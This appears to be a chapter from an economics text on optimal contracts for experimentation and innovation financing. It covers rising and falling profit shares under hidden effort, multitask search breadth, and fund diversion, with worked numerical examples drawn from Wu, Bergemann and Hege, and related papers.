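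In this example, paying the current incentive cost is a far worse mistake than paying a constant share, because a schedule that climbs too steeply loses her nearly a year of work when success is most likely.

### How much effort to ask for

The investor still has to choose T, the point at which the inventor should stop if he has not succeeded. Suppose she extends the work slightly beyond T. The extra effort succeeds with probability f(T) per unit, in which case she keeps 1 − b(T) of the prize. But the share she must give him at the end also rises, by b′(T) per unit of effort, and the share at every earlier date has to rise with it to stop him from waiting. She pays this increase if he succeeds before T, which happens with probability F(T).

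Both effects carry the same discount factor, e^(−rT), because the increase in the share is smaller at earlier dates by just the amount that earlier payments are worth more. Her profit from stopping at T is therefore

$$J(T)=\int_0^T e^{-rz}\Big[f(z)\big(1-b(z)\big)-F(z)\,b'(z)\Big]dz ,$$

and she chooses the T that makes this largest. She is in much the same position as an employer who can hire one more worker only by raising everyone's wage. The bracket is the derivative of F(z)(1 − b(z)), the chance of success times what she would keep if she paid b(z) for it whenever it came.

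Asking the agent to work part-time or take breaks would not earn her more. Wu shows that any such schedule earns her at most a weighted average of her earnings from full-time work with different stopping points, so full-time work with the best stopping point earns her at least as much. The proof covers every contract she could offer, and any optimal contract has the share given above at almost every date on which the agent works.

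With λ_H = 0.5, the gain from further work is always larger than the incentive cost, so she never wants him to stop. After a year, the gain is 0.21 and the cost is 0.07. They are closest after about 2.4 years, at 0.053 and 0.034, and the cost rises little after that.

If hard tasks are slower than before, with λ_H = 0.25, and nothing else changes, even a hard task is still worth its effort cost of 0.2. An owner would therefore never give up, and the project would be worth £320,000 to him. The investor's calculation is then as follows.

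The incentive cost starts at 18 per cent and climbs towards 80 per cent, because a pessimistic inventor needs most of the prize to keep going. After about 0.95 years of work, it has reached 38 per cent and is rising quickly. The gain from a little more work is then about 0.155 per unit of effort, which equals the cost of raising the earlier shares, so she stops there. Working backwards, she finds that the share should start at 30 per cent, rise to 38 per cent by the time he stops and stay there. Closing the project at that date would save her nothing, since a share of 38 per cent only just covers the last bit of effort.

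When he stops, further work would still bring success at an expected rate of 0.53 a year, worth more than two and a half times the cost of effort. Stopping therefore wastes about £24,000 of the project's value. But if she wanted him to work until he succeeded, his share would have to start at 38 per cent and rise towards 80 per cent. His surplus would be about £91,000, and she would earn £229,000. By stopping early, she reduces his surplus to £40,000 and earns £257,000.

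The bracket in J(T) turns positive again after about 3.8 years. By then both parties are almost certain that the task is hard, so the incentive cost has nearly stopped rising and extra work barely affects the earlier shares. But the profit from this late work is tiny, because it is discounted and so many projects have already succeeded. It does not make up for the losses in between, so she has to compare total profits rather than just find a point where the gain equals the cost.

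If a hard task is impossible, λ_H is zero and Wu's assumption that γ is below λ_H fails. Even an owner would then eventually give up, after 1.10 years if λ_E = 2 and the other numbers are unchanged. Under the same rule, the investor stops the work after 0.55 years, while the share rises from 35 to 40 per cent.

Li's model covers tasks that are not worth the effort if they are hard, including impossible ones. In these cases too, the principal asks for no more work than an owner would do, and often for less, because the agent's surplus grows with the length of the project. Everyone agrees that the work should end at some point and disagrees only about when. But with λ_H = 0.25, the investor ends a search that an owner would never have abandoned.

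### Where the rise comes from

When λ_H equals λ_E, the difficulty is known and the share is flat at γ/λ, as in the earlier case. The inventor's effort is still hidden, so the rise in Wu's model must come from learning. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, also find bonuses that rise as the agent grows more pessimistic, in a setting where he privately knows his ability.

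Without learning, hidden effort can even make the share fall. In *Dynamic Moral Hazard and Stopping*, Mason and Välimäki (2011) study a risk-neutral agent who cannot pay the principal. His chance of success depends only on his effort, in a way both parties know. The main difference from Wu's model is that each extra unit of effort is harder for him than the last. If the principal can commit and is at least as patient as the agent, the agent's pay for success and his effort both fall over time. If the two parties are equally patient, pay and effort fall towards zero.

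In Mason and Välimäki's model, the agent works until the cost of a little more effort equals his pay for success minus the value of being able to try again tomorrow. That value is positive because pay high enough to cover his hardest hour more than covers the easier ones. He therefore wants to put off some of today's work, and the principal discourages this by paying less for later success. In Wu's model, every hour costs the same, so when the success rate is known, the flat share leaves the agent no surplus and the principal has no reason to lower the share later.

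The rising share therefore depends on steady effort costs as well as learning. Neither model covers an inventor who tires as he works longer hours on a task whose difficulty nobody knows. In that case, the investor would have one reason to raise the share over time and another to lower it.

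## Setting the share when the hidden choice is how many approaches to try

Suppose now that the inventor enjoys laboratory work and would test his existing compounds for nothing, but dislikes thinking up new ones, which takes effort that only he bears. The investor no longer has to pay him to run tests. She does have to pay him to think up new compounds, because he will stick with his old ones for too long if he gets only part of the reward for a new one.

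### Jobs with more than one duty

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests do not measure. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more goods of worse quality, or wear out the machines.

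In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how burdensome the worker finds his job depends only on the total attention he gives to all his duties, so a higher reward for one duty draws attention away from the others. An employer should pay less for a duty she can measure well if it takes time from one she can't. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even when she can measure part of his output well. She can also shift his attention to a neglected duty without paying more, by restricting the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the argument holds even if the worker is not risk-averse.

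Wu applies the idea to a search that unfolds over time, and believes this is the first dynamic version of the multitask problem. But Szydlowski (2019), in *Incentives, project choice, and dynamic multitasking*, had already combined multitasking with moral hazard in continuous time. In that paper, hidden effort distorts which projects a firm invests in, and as past performance improves, the firm picks projects that require pay to depend more strongly on results. Wu's agent instead chooses among approaches to a single task.

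The investor cannot see how the inventor divides his time between starting new approaches and working on the ones he already has. A success may depend on both, so she cannot pay extra for starting new approaches alone and can only change his share.

### Breadth, depth and the chance of success

In the search without a principal, the agent opened a new approach only when all those he had already started had received equal effort. Wu uses this to replace the list of approaches with two numbers. Breadth, x, is the number of approaches the agent has started, and depth is the effort each has received. The agent supplies one unit of effort per unit of time, so depth at date t is t/x.

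Breadth is continuous in this version, so the distribution of success times doesn't kink whenever the inventor opens an approach. One can think of x as the number of large batches of compounds he opens, including fractions of a batch. Wu shows that this version is the limit of the earlier one as approaches become cheaper, less likely to be valid and quicker to test.

A batch costs c to think up and contains ν₀ valid compounds on average. The number of valid compounds in x batches follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events, with mean ν₀x. If the success rate is λ, each valid compound has succeeded by date t with probability 1 − e^(−λt/x). The chance that none has done so is exp(−ν₀x(1 − e^(−λt/x))). With p₀ as the initial probability that the task is easy, the chance of success by date t is therefore

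$$F(x,t)=1-p_0\,e^{-\nu_0x\left(1-e^{-\lambda_E t/x}\right)}-(1-p_0)\,e^{-\nu_0x\left(1-e^{-\lambda_H t/x}\right)} .$$

An owner who keeps the whole prize has to decide how fast to open batches. Suppose he considers putting off a small one for a moment. Write F_x for the amount by which extra breadth raises the chance that he has already succeeded, and F_t for the rate at which success arrives from deeper work on the batches he has. By waiting, he gives up rF_x, the value of succeeding slightly sooner. In return, he saves a moment's interest on the cost c if the task is still unsolved, and he may never have to pay c at all, because his existing batches may succeed first. On the best path the two sides are equal:

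$$r\,F_x=c\,\big[r(1-F)+F_t\big].$$

If he knows the difficulty, this condition holds at a constant depth, so he opens batches at a steady rate. With the parameters from one of Wu's examples (λ = 1, c = 0.5, ν₀ = 0.85 and r = 1) and the prize still £1 million, an owner opens a new batch for every 2.2 years of work. He succeeds after 2.9 years on average, and the project is worth £87,000 to him.

If he does not know how difficult the task is, the depth rises over time from a level suited to his initial belief towards the level he would choose if he knew the task was hard. The thresholds in the earlier search rise in a similar way.

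### What a constant share buys

An inventor with a constant share α behaves like an owner whose prize is only α. A new batch of approaches costs more relative to this smaller prize, so he works longer on the old ones. Wu proves that a larger share leads to a broader search at every date, whether or not the difficulty is known. The investor would earn nothing if she gave him the whole prize, so she always keeps part of it, and he always searches more narrowly than an owner would.

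The numbers above give the following results for four constant shares:

| Constant share | Work per batch | Average wait for success | Investor earns | Inventor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 years | 7.1 years | £50,000 | £1,000 |
| 66% | 4.0 years | 4.7 years | £59,000 | £11,000 |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 3.5 years | £44,000 | £39,000 |
| 100% | 2.2 years | 2.9 years | £0 | £87,000 |

The best constant share for the investor is 66 per cent. Together the two then earn about £70,000, which is about £17,000 less than an owner would have made, because the search is narrow.

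The inventor's share must also exceed c/ν₀, about 59 per cent, or he will not open any batches. Opening a batch costs him half the prize, and however long he works on it, it yields at most 0.85 valid compounds on average.

### Choosing the search first and the share afterwards

To find the best share when it can change over time, Wu first works out what it costs to get the inventor to search to a given breadth by a given date.

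Suppose again that the inventor thinks of putting off a small batch for a moment. With a changing share, succeeding now instead of a moment later is worth rα − α′ to him, as it was when he had a single method, so he is willing to open the batch now if

$$(r\alpha-\alpha')\,F_x=c\,\big[r(1-F)+F_t\big].$$

Dividing by rF_x gives the familiar law α − α′/r = I, where the incentive cost is now

$$I(x,t)=\frac{c\,\big[r(1-F)+F_t\big]}{r\,F_x}.$$

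This is the constant share just large enough to bring him to breadth x by date t. It rises with breadth and, for a given breadth, falls with time. On an owner's path the share is 100 per cent, since only someone who keeps everything would search that broadly. When the difficulty is known, the share depends only on the depth. In the example, it is 100 per cent at a depth of 2.2 years per batch and 66 per cent at 4.0, and it approaches 59 per cent as the depth grows.

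The second step is to write the investor's profit in terms of the search instead of the share. She keeps 1 − α of a success, and integrating by parts with the help of the law above gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,(1-\alpha)\,dF=\int_0^\infty r\,e^{-rt}\,F(x,t)\,\big(1-I(x,t)\big)\,dt .$$

The share has now dropped out. At each date, she can simply look for the breadth that makes F(1 − I) as large as possible, the chance of success so far times what she would keep if she paid the incentive cost. At that breadth,

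$$F_x\,(1-I)=F\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}.$$

The left side is her gain from a slightly broader search, and the right side is what she pays for it. A stronger incentive at date t also raises the share at every earlier date, so she pays the increase on every project that has succeeded by date t. The same was true when she chose how long an inventor with a single method should work.

The last step is to recover the share from the chosen path x*(t). The share is again the discounted average of incentive costs from the present onwards, with I(x*(s), s) in place of γ/h(s).

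Wu rules out larger deviations in the same way as for a single method. If the inventor has breadth y at date t, adding a little more changes his payoff in proportion to I(x*,t) − I(y,t). Since I rises with breadth, his best choice at every date is x*, the breadth she planned for.

### Why the share falls when the difficulty is known

With a single method of known difficulty, the incentive cost and the share both stayed constant. Here a broader search has a higher incentive cost even though nobody learns about the difficulty, so the investor can lower the share by accepting a narrower search.

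She accepts more of this narrowing as time passes. Early on, few projects have succeeded, so raising the rewards for those that have costs her little. Later, most have succeeded, so raising the rewards costs more, and a broader search helps only the few projects that remain. In the long run, she cares mainly about keeping the incentive cost low. Wu proves that the share falls strictly over time and tends to c/ν₀, the floor below which the inventor opens nothing.

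A batch opened in the first year can succeed in that year or any later one, so the investor wants batches opened early. A falling share encourages this, because an inventor who delays a new batch risks succeeding only after his share has dropped. In the example, the investor promises 66.6 per cent at the start and lets the share fall by about 0.8 points in the first year, which gives as strong an incentive as a constant share of 67.4 per cent.

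If she can offer only spot contracts, deciding each day what to offer that day, the share stays constant. Rewards for past successes no longer concern her, and with a known difficulty and a constant depth, she faces the same choice every day. Wu constructs an equilibrium in which each party's choice depends only on the state of the search. She always offers 66.0 per cent, and the inventor keeps the depth at 3.96 years per batch. If she offered nothing for a day, he would work on his old batches for free but open no new ones, and at that depth the new batches are worth more to her than the saving.

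This is also the best constant share from the earlier table. The next table sets it beside the share she would choose if she could commit:

| Years without success | Share with commitment | Work per batch with commitment | Batches opened with commitment | Batches opened at a constant 66.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 3.8 years | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 65.2% | 4.0 years | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 4.3 years | 1.16 | 1.26 |
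| 10 | 61.7% | 4.9 years | 2.05 | 2.53 |
| 20 | 60.0% | 5.9 years | 3.40 | 5.05 |

With commitment, the search is broader than under the constant share for the first 21 months (though only by about 2 per cent after a year) and narrower from then on. After twenty years, the inventor has opened about a third fewer batches. The gap keeps growing, and Wu proves that the ratio of the breadth with commitment to the breadth under the constant share tends to zero.

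However, commitment raises the investor's expected earnings only slightly in this example, from about £59,100 to about £59,200. The committed share stays close to 66 per cent in the years when success is most likely. By the time it has fallen noticeably, few projects are still running and she discounts their returns heavily. By contrast, in the worked example where the inventor had a single method and hid only whether he worked, the best constant share cost her £26,000. Although the falling share is a clear theoretical result, an investor with these numbers could offer a flat 66 per cent.

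Wu contrasts the falling share with the deferred rewards in the models of Rogerson, Spear and Srivastava, and Sannikov. In those models, effort raises output only in the period when the agent makes it, so the principal has no special reason to want it early. The share also falls for a different reason than in models where the agent can divert the project's money and wants the project to last. In Wu's model, both parties want success as soon as possible and disagree only about how much boldness is worth paying for.

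### When pessimism pushes the share back up

If the difficulty is unknown, failure also makes the inventor less willing to open new batches. The effect is strongest when a hard task can't be solved at all, because a new batch is then worthless unless the task is easy.

Let q be the probability the inventor currently assigns to the task being easy, given that he has not yet succeeded. Once he has nearly exhausted his old batches, he needs a share of at least c/(ν₀q) to open more. This minimum is the earlier one divided by q, so it rises as q falls.

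Wu plots the best share for tasks of this kind with λ_E = 3, λ_H = 0, ν₀ = 0.9, c = 0.3 and r = 1. If both parties start out 70 per cent sure that the task is easy, the share rises from about 61 to 64 per cent. Meanwhile, the inventor's belief falls to 52 per cent, which raises the floor from 48 to 64 per cent. As his belief nears 52 per cent, he almost stops opening batches, but he keeps working on the old ones because that work is free.

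An owner would have kept opening batches until his belief fell to 33 per cent. He would have had a 55 per cent chance of eventually solving the task, compared with 38 per cent for the inventor. The investor could get a broader search by letting the share rise further, but she would then have to pay more for early successes too. The value of waiting already puts the opening share about two percentage points above the incentive cost of 58.6 per cent.

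The share can fall before it rises. If the parties begin 90 per cent sure that the task is easy, and nothing else changes, the share starts at 49.0 per cent, dips to about 48.2 in the second year and then climbs back to about 49. While the parties remain confident, the investor lowers the share for the same reasons as when the difficulty is known. As failures accumulate, the inventor's pessimism outweighs those reasons and the share rises.

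If hard tasks are slow but solvable, the share must eventually fall again. Wu proves that the depth then grows without limit until the inventor succeeds. At a great enough depth, a valid compound succeeds even on a hard task, so a new batch offers almost the same prospects on a hard task as on an easy one. The inventor's pessimism about the difficulty then hardly matters, and the share tends to c/ν₀ from above. The share does not tend to c/ν₀ when hard tasks are impossible, because no amount of work on a valid compound would solve them.

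Together, the two forces can make the share fall, rise and fall again. Wu interprets such a contract as tolerating early failure to some degree, an idea Manso studied in a two-period model in 2011. Wu's example of this pattern uses λ_E = 3, λ_H = 0.05, a 95 per cent initial belief that the task is easy, and the other numbers as before. But the share recalculated from these parameters does not rise. It falls from about 46 per cent to 43 in the first three years, then very slowly over the next several years.

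The pattern does appear with other numbers. If λ_H is 0.005 and the initial belief is 90 per cent, the share falls from 49.0 to about 48.2 per cent, recovers to about 48.8 by the fifth year and then declines again. The share can therefore change direction twice, as Wu says, but the rise in the middle is only about half a percentage point here, which would be hard to notice in a real contract.

The final fall can also take a very long time. With Wu's parameters, the floor is 33 per cent, but the share is still 42 per cent after ten years, when the probability that the inventor has already succeeded is 84 per cent. After a hundred years, the share would be about 36 per cent. A valid compound on a hard task takes twenty times as long to succeed as the same amount of work on a λ = 1 task, so it takes a long time to reach the depth at which difficulty stops mattering. For most projects, the share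 in the first few years matters much more than its eventual level.

### Which contracts the result covers

Wu's method relies on the approaches being equally promising at the start. If some looked better than others, breadth and average depth would no longer describe the state of the search, and the investor would have to track how much work each kind of approach had received. Wu expects the main ideas to carry over to the inventor's own search, but does not solve for the contract for such a search.

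The theorem also compares only contracts that produce what Wu calls an interior response, where the inventor always opens some new batches and always does some further work on old ones. The constant share with known difficulty is a borderline case, because all his effort then goes into bringing new batches up to the depth of the old ones. The profit formula still holds there, so comparing £59,100 with £59,200 is valid.

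The results on the share's long-run behavior also assume that an optimal contract with an interior response exists. Wu shows how such a contract must behave, but does not prove that one exists for every set of parameters. The example with a known difficulty does not need this assumption, because the path that maximizes F(1 − I) has breadth and depth rising at every date. It therefore meets the theorem's conditions, and the falling share is the best of its class.

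Deadlines fall outside that class. Suppose the investor promised the inventor a good share for five years and nothing afterwards. He would stop opening batches some time before the deadline, because a new one would have too little time to repay its cost. His response would no longer be interior, and Wu's proof does not establish whether the investor would earn more or less than with the best smooth share.

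A deadline may change the search substantially. Schneider and Wolf (2019), in *Aspiration, Inspiration and Perspiration*, study an agent who must solve a problem by a fixed date. He can take a diligent route that eventually leads to a solution, or a creative one that is quicker but may be impossible. He concentrates on the creative route when the deadline is far off, switches to the diligent one as it gets closer, and returns to the creative one when little time is left. An investor who set a deadline to hurry the inventor could therefore change which approaches he tries as well as how many.

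## Setting the share when the agent can divert the project's money

In the cases so far, the investor paid only for success. But a battery laboratory needs materials and equipment, which the inventor cannot afford. Suppose the investor advances him £100,000 at the start of each year and cannot see whether he spends it on the project or on himself. The advances stop when he succeeds, so his share has to make up for the later advances he could have kept for himself.

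Bergemann and Hege (1997) work out the share for this case in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning*. The task in their model is either easy or impossible. If it is easy, spending a year's advance on the project brings success with probability λ. The investor can commit to the whole schedule of shares and to the date funding ends.

### The option on next year's money

Let m be the yearly advance as a fraction of the prize, p_t the belief in year t that the task is easy, and δ the weight both parties put on money due a year later. In the last year, the inventor spends the advance properly if p_tλα_t ≥ m. In earlier years, he gains more by keeping the advance, because the project also survives, the next advance arrives, and he remains as optimistic as before.

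Write G_{t+1} for what the rest of the contract is worth to him if the task is easy. If the task is impossible, honest work never pays, so the rest is worth nothing. He spends this year's money properly if

$$p_t\lambda\,\alpha_t+\delta\,p_t(1-\lambda)\,G_{t+1}\ \ge\ m+\delta\,p_t\,G_{t+1}.$$

On the left are the reward for success this year and the prospect of another try if an easy task has not yet yielded. On the right are the money he keeps and another try next year with his belief intact. The lowest share that satisfies the condition is

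$$\alpha_t=\frac{m}{\lambda p_t}+\delta\,G_{t+1},\qquad\text{where}\qquad G_t=\frac{m}{p_t}+\delta\,G_{t+1}.$$

The first term of α_t matches the money the agent gives up this year. The second is the value of the option to use the project's later money. The share only has to deter him from keeping a single advance. Bergemann and Hege prove that an agent who is willing to work at one belief is willing to work at any higher one, so he would go back to work after one diversion.

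Take a three-year contract with a £1 million prize, λ = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and an initial belief of 0.8:

| Year | Belief in "easy" | Share matching this year's money | Share for the option | Total share | Share if he could only idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 25.0% | 29.7% | 54.7% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 30.0% | 18.0% | 48.0% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 40.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

In the second year, keeping the money gives him £100,000 at once and leaves him a third-year prospect worth £120,000. A share of 48 per cent makes working worth the same £220,000, with £160,000 coming from a possible success that year and £60,000 from the year after. If the investor set the shares to match only the money he could keep each year, at 25, 30 and 40 per cent, he would keep the first two advances and work only in the third year. She would then expect to lose about £77,000.

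The last column shows the share he would need if he could not touch the money but working took effort he valued at £100,000 a year. That share rises over time to 40 per cent, whereas the share needed when he can take the money falls to 40 per cent. An idle inventor with no access to the money gains only the value of waiting, which is modest. An inventor who can take the money has up to £200,000 of later advances still to come at the start and none at the end.

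With diversion, the share would fall even without learning. If both parties knew that the task was easy, the shares would be 37.1, 29.0 and 20.0 per cent with diversion, and a flat 20 per cent with hidden effort. The two problems are equivalent only if success also ends the benefit of idling, though Bergemann and Hege describe them as equivalent. Success might end that benefit for a salaried researcher whose comfortable post disappears when the project is finished.

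Other agents want a project to last for reasons besides theft. *Delegation and Learning* (Datta, 2020) studies a manager who earns rents while a firm is learning whether a new business is profitable. After a success, the firm may bring in a specialist to run the business, so the manager may prefer projects that fail.

A diverted pound may also be worth less than a pound to the person who diverts it. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) includes a parameter for the agent's benefit from each pound of funding. If the inventor got only 50 pence of benefit from every pound he took, every share in the table's total column would halve.

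### When the share falls throughout and when it rises first

As the inventor grows more pessimistic, the share needed to match the current year's money rises, but the option loses value because fewer advances remain. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the parties discount the future.

Without discounting, the share falls by m each year, whatever the beliefs. In the example it goes from 60 to 50 to 40 per cent. If a pound due next year is worth 60 pence today, the shares are 41.2, 42.0 and 40.0 per cent. The share rises at first because an impatient inventor puts little value on distant advances, so his growing pessimism has more effect than the loss of future advances. It falls near the end, when the loss of the last advances has the larger effect.

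Bergemann and Hege prove that the share changes direction at most once, and only from rising to falling. It falls throughout if δ is close enough to 1. The formula also implies that the share falls between the last two periods whenever the final belief is above 1 − δ. They plot the share for a project with monthly advances over about four years, a 4 per cent monthly chance of success if the task is easy, and δ = 0.99. The share drops from about two-thirds to just under a half, and most of the opening share pays for the option.

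They frontload the share, although it may rise early on. They also provide the funding as early as possible, advancing the full amount in every period until the end.

Bergemann and Hege connect their result to the fact that founders' shares shrink from one round of venture funding to the next. The comparison is suggestive, but founders' shares would also shrink if they sold part of the company at a fair price in each round.

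### Ending sooner, and other ways to shrink the option

As with hidden effort, a longer contract raises the inventor's share in every earlier year. With the same numbers, the trade-off looks like this:

| Length of contract | First-year share | Value of project | Inventor earns | Investor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25.0% | £300,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| 2 years | 38.5% | £426,000 | £208,000 | £218,000 |
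| 3 years | 54.7% | £475,000 | £338,000 | £137,000 |
| 4 years | 76.6% | £489,000 | £513,000 | −£23,000 |

An investor who sets the terms stops funding the project after two years. In Bergemann and Hege's model, investors compete and the entrepreneur receives all the surplus, so the project continues as long as an investor can break even. In this example, that would mean three full advances and about £85,000 in the fourth year. An owner would have paid for the fourth year in full, so the work ends too soon even under the best terms for the inventor.

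Smaller advances do not solve the problem. Suppose the investor spreads the £200,000 of the two-year contract over four years, with half the money and half the chance of success in each. The inventor's first-year share rises from 38.5 to 42.7 per cent, because he can now look forward to three later advances instead of one. His total earnings fall slightly, but the delay reduces the project's value by much more, so the investor's earnings drop from £218,000 to about £165,000. Bergemann and Hege therefore find that an investor who can commit should fund at the full rate and then stop, apart from a reduced advance in a final winding-down period.

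The equipment may still be worth something after a failure. If it would sell for £100,000 at the end of the third year and the inventor holds ordinary shares in the company, he would receive part of the sale even if he had kept the advance and done nothing. To make him work in the third year, his share would have to rise from 40 to 44.4 per cent, and his share in the earlier years would have to rise too.

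The investor should therefore take the whole £100,000. She can do this with a mixture of debt and ordinary shares, or with convertible preferred stock, which gives her a fixed claim if the project fails and which she can exchange for ordinary shares if it succeeds. The sale also repays part of her outlay, so she can afford to fund the work for longer. Bergemann and Hege assume that the inventor cannot affect the resale value. If he could sell the equipment himself or wear it out, he could divert its value too. They also warn that an investor who holds only debt may close the project too early in order to collect what she is owed.

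She could instead pay for an audit that reveals how he spent a year's money, and penalise him if he kept it. He then needs no share in the audited year, and his option in all earlier years is smaller. In the example, an audit in the third year reduces his expected earnings by about £130,000, compared with £219,000 for an audit in the first. But she pays for the later audit only if the project gets that far, which happens 40 per cent of the time. The later audit saves her nearly twice as much per pound of expected, discounted cost. Bergemann and Hege prove that auditing is always most cost-effective towards the end.

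Replacing managers can also reduce the pay needed to prevent diversion. A manager who will stay for only one year can't divert the money and wait for later advances, so their expected pay has to match only that year's money. But the founder and the investor have to give each new manager part of the prize, so Bergemann and Hege schedule replacements late, and only when the founder's own contract would end too early.

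Dividing the project into stages makes the next round of funding depend on an intermediate result, so the agent can no longer count on more money if he delays. In *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, the principal gives the agent a longer deadline in the second stage if he succeeds early in the first, and replaces him, if she can, when he succeeds late.

### Seeing the diversion without being able to stop it

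All these contracts rely on commitment. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) studies the case without it. At each moment, the entrepreneur proposes a share for that moment alone, and the investor accepts or refuses. The investor cannot promise to refuse later proposals on which she would break even.

To apply this model to the inventor, suppose that success comes at a rate of 0.5 a year if the task is easy, full funding is £100,000 a year, and the discount rate is 0.1. The investor needs an expected return of £100,000 a year to cover her advances, and the inventor needs at least another £100,000 a year not to divert the money. The project's expected return therefore has to be at least £200,000 a year, which requires a belief of at least 0.4 that the task is easy. An owner would continue until that belief fell to 0.2. Funding therefore stops too early, whether or not the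 investor can see how the inventor uses the money.

Since the inventor makes the proposals, he leaves the investor just enough to break even and keeps a share of 1 − m/(λp). His share falls from 75 per cent when the belief is 0.8 to 50 per cent when it is 0.4. The share is frontloaded here because a more pessimistic investor needs more of the prize to cover the same advance.

The two cases differ in how fast the money arrives. Suppose the investor can see what the agent does with the money but cannot prove it in court. If he keeps today's money, both know that they have learned nothing about the project. Its prospects are unchanged, so he can make the same proposal tomorrow and she has no reason to refuse. With full funding, he could do this forever and collect a stream worth £1 million, as much as the whole prize.

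She can only fix this by funding him more slowly. In the model, she accepts each proposal with a probability below one, which reduces the flow of money over many short periods. As the belief approaches 0.4, the project's expected return barely covers the two claims of £100,000 a year. Nothing is left to pay him for giving up the option, so the option has to become worthless, and funding slows almost to a stop.

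For the inventor's numbers, the equations in Bergemann and Hege give the following rates:

| Belief in "easy" | Inventor's share | Funding rate if she sees how he uses the money | Funding rate if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 75% | 26% of full rate | 67% of full rate |
| 0.67 | 70% | 12% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 67% | 7% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 0% | Funding ends |

The share falls over time whether or not she can see. Funding is frontloaded when she can see, but speeds up when she cannot.

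### Why hidden use can loosen the funding

If the investor cannot see how the inventor uses the money, she becomes more pessimistic after every advance that brings no success, even if he kept the money. After a limited number of advances, her belief falls to 0.4 and she stops, so her mistaken pessimism prevents him from restarting the project forever and partly substitutes for a commitment to stop funding.

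Secrecy lets the entrepreneur profit from manipulating the investor's beliefs, so she must also pay him to give up that advantage. Bergemann and Hege show that when there is no fixed deadline, the limit on future funding always matters more than this extra rent. At every belief, hidden use allows at least as much funding as visible use, and the entrepreneur is better off while the investor still breaks even.

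This ranking assumes that the investor can commit to staying uninformed, even though she cannot commit to anything else. It reverses when the project has a short enough fixed deadline, because the deadline already limits how long the agent can divert money.

To see why the funding speeds up, write c = m/λ for the money needed per expected success on an easy task, as a fraction of the prize. In the example, c is 0.2. Where the investor cannot fund at the full rate, the fraction of full funding is

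$$\varphi(p)=\frac{r}{\lambda}\,\frac{p-2c}{(2p-1)\,c}.$$

At dates further before the stopping date, the belief is higher, so the project has more surplus to pay the inventor with, but he also has more future funding to lose by succeeding. If the prize is more than four times the money needed per expected success (c below 0.25), then going back from the stopping date, the surplus at first grows faster than the value of that future funding. The investor can therefore fund the last phase in full. The prospect of full funding later gives the inventor more to lose by succeeding early, so she has to limit funding in the early phase.

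If c is above 0.25, the pattern reverses and the funding rate falls over time, as it does when she can see how he uses the money. Suppose the full rate of funding is £150,000 a year, so that c = 0.3. The funding rate is then 22 per cent of the full rate at a belief of 0.8, 17 per cent at 0.7, and zero at 0.6.

In the published version of *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2005) summarise the hidden case by saying that funding loosens over time. The earlier version shows that this is true only for rich enough projects, and that some of those are fully funded throughout.

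Patience makes the problem worse. At a belief of 0.8, halving the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the hidden-use funding rate from 67 to 33 per cent, because later money becomes more tempting. Success ends the relationship, so an agent who cares more about the future is more reluctant to succeed. In many other repeated relationships, patience helps people cooperate because they care more about losing the relationship. A larger prize helps, and at £1.5 million the investor could fund the hidden case in full throughout.

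### Delaying the money, or using it early

In *Incentives for Experimenting Agents*, Hörner and Samuelson (2009) also study a principal who funds hidden experiments and cannot commit to future actions. They describe a dynamic agency cost, which arises because the principal has to pay the agent more to risk success today when the agent can expect to earn more after a failure.

In the three-year example, an investor who could commit would stop after two years and earn £218,000. But if those years bring no success, a third year would earn her another £50,000, because she would spend £100,000 for a 25 per cent chance of keeping 60 per cent of the prize. Without commitment, she cannot credibly refuse to fund it. The inventor expects the third advance from the start, so she has to offer him the three-year schedule and earns only £137,000.

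Delay can reduce this cost. If he expected her to pause for two years before the last advance, the option would be worth less to him, and his first-year share would fall from 54.7 to 51.6 per cent. She would earn about £152,000 despite the delay. In this example, though, she would prefer to fund him at once when the pause began, so he would not expect her to wait. A delay is credible only if, when it is due to begin, waiting is at least as good for her as funding him immediately.

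Hörner and Samuelson find that deliberate delay can arise in Markov equilibria, in which the parties' choices depend only on their current beliefs about the project. They also find equilibria outside this class that are better for the principal, and sometimes for both parties. The efficient ones have as much experimentation as possible in an initial phase, then switch to the worst equilibrium available from then on.

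Early experiments are the most valuable, and the agent has little reason to wait for later money because he expects little of it. If the inventor expected almost nothing after the second year, the investor could offer him close to the two-year schedule and earn close to £218,000. In these equilibria, the agent's effort and the money that pays for it come early, but the result does not show whether his share of each success falls.

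The switch is the weak point because, when it arrives, both parties may see that they would do better by carrying on, and nothing prevents them from agreeing to do so. Bergemann and Hege consider a similar threat in a case where both parties know the task is easy and the investor can see how the money is used. If any diversion led to slower funding from then on, the inventor would work at the full rate, and the project would be worth £667,000 to him instead of £600,000. They reject this equilibrium because the investor breaks even whether or not she carries out the threat, while the inventor gains if she doesn't.

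## Setting pay when promises last only one period

In the projects discussed so far, the work ended with success. Most employees keep working after a good result, which gives them a different reason to hold back effort. A good quarter makes the job look easy, so the employer offers tougher terms for the next one. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

The problem was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning, because a factory that beat its target got a higher one the next year. Bhaskar finds it in private firms too. Many firms adjust their salespeople's quotas based on past sales, and workplace studies going back to 1931 describe workers who kept output low and punished colleagues who produced more.

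Theorists of the ratchet effect have usually assumed that the worker knows from the start how hard his job is. In *The Curse of Long Horizons*, V. Bhaskar and George Mailath assume instead that the worker and the employer are equally uncertain about this at first. In their model, the employer can offer only spot contracts, which last one period.

### A new machine and its operator

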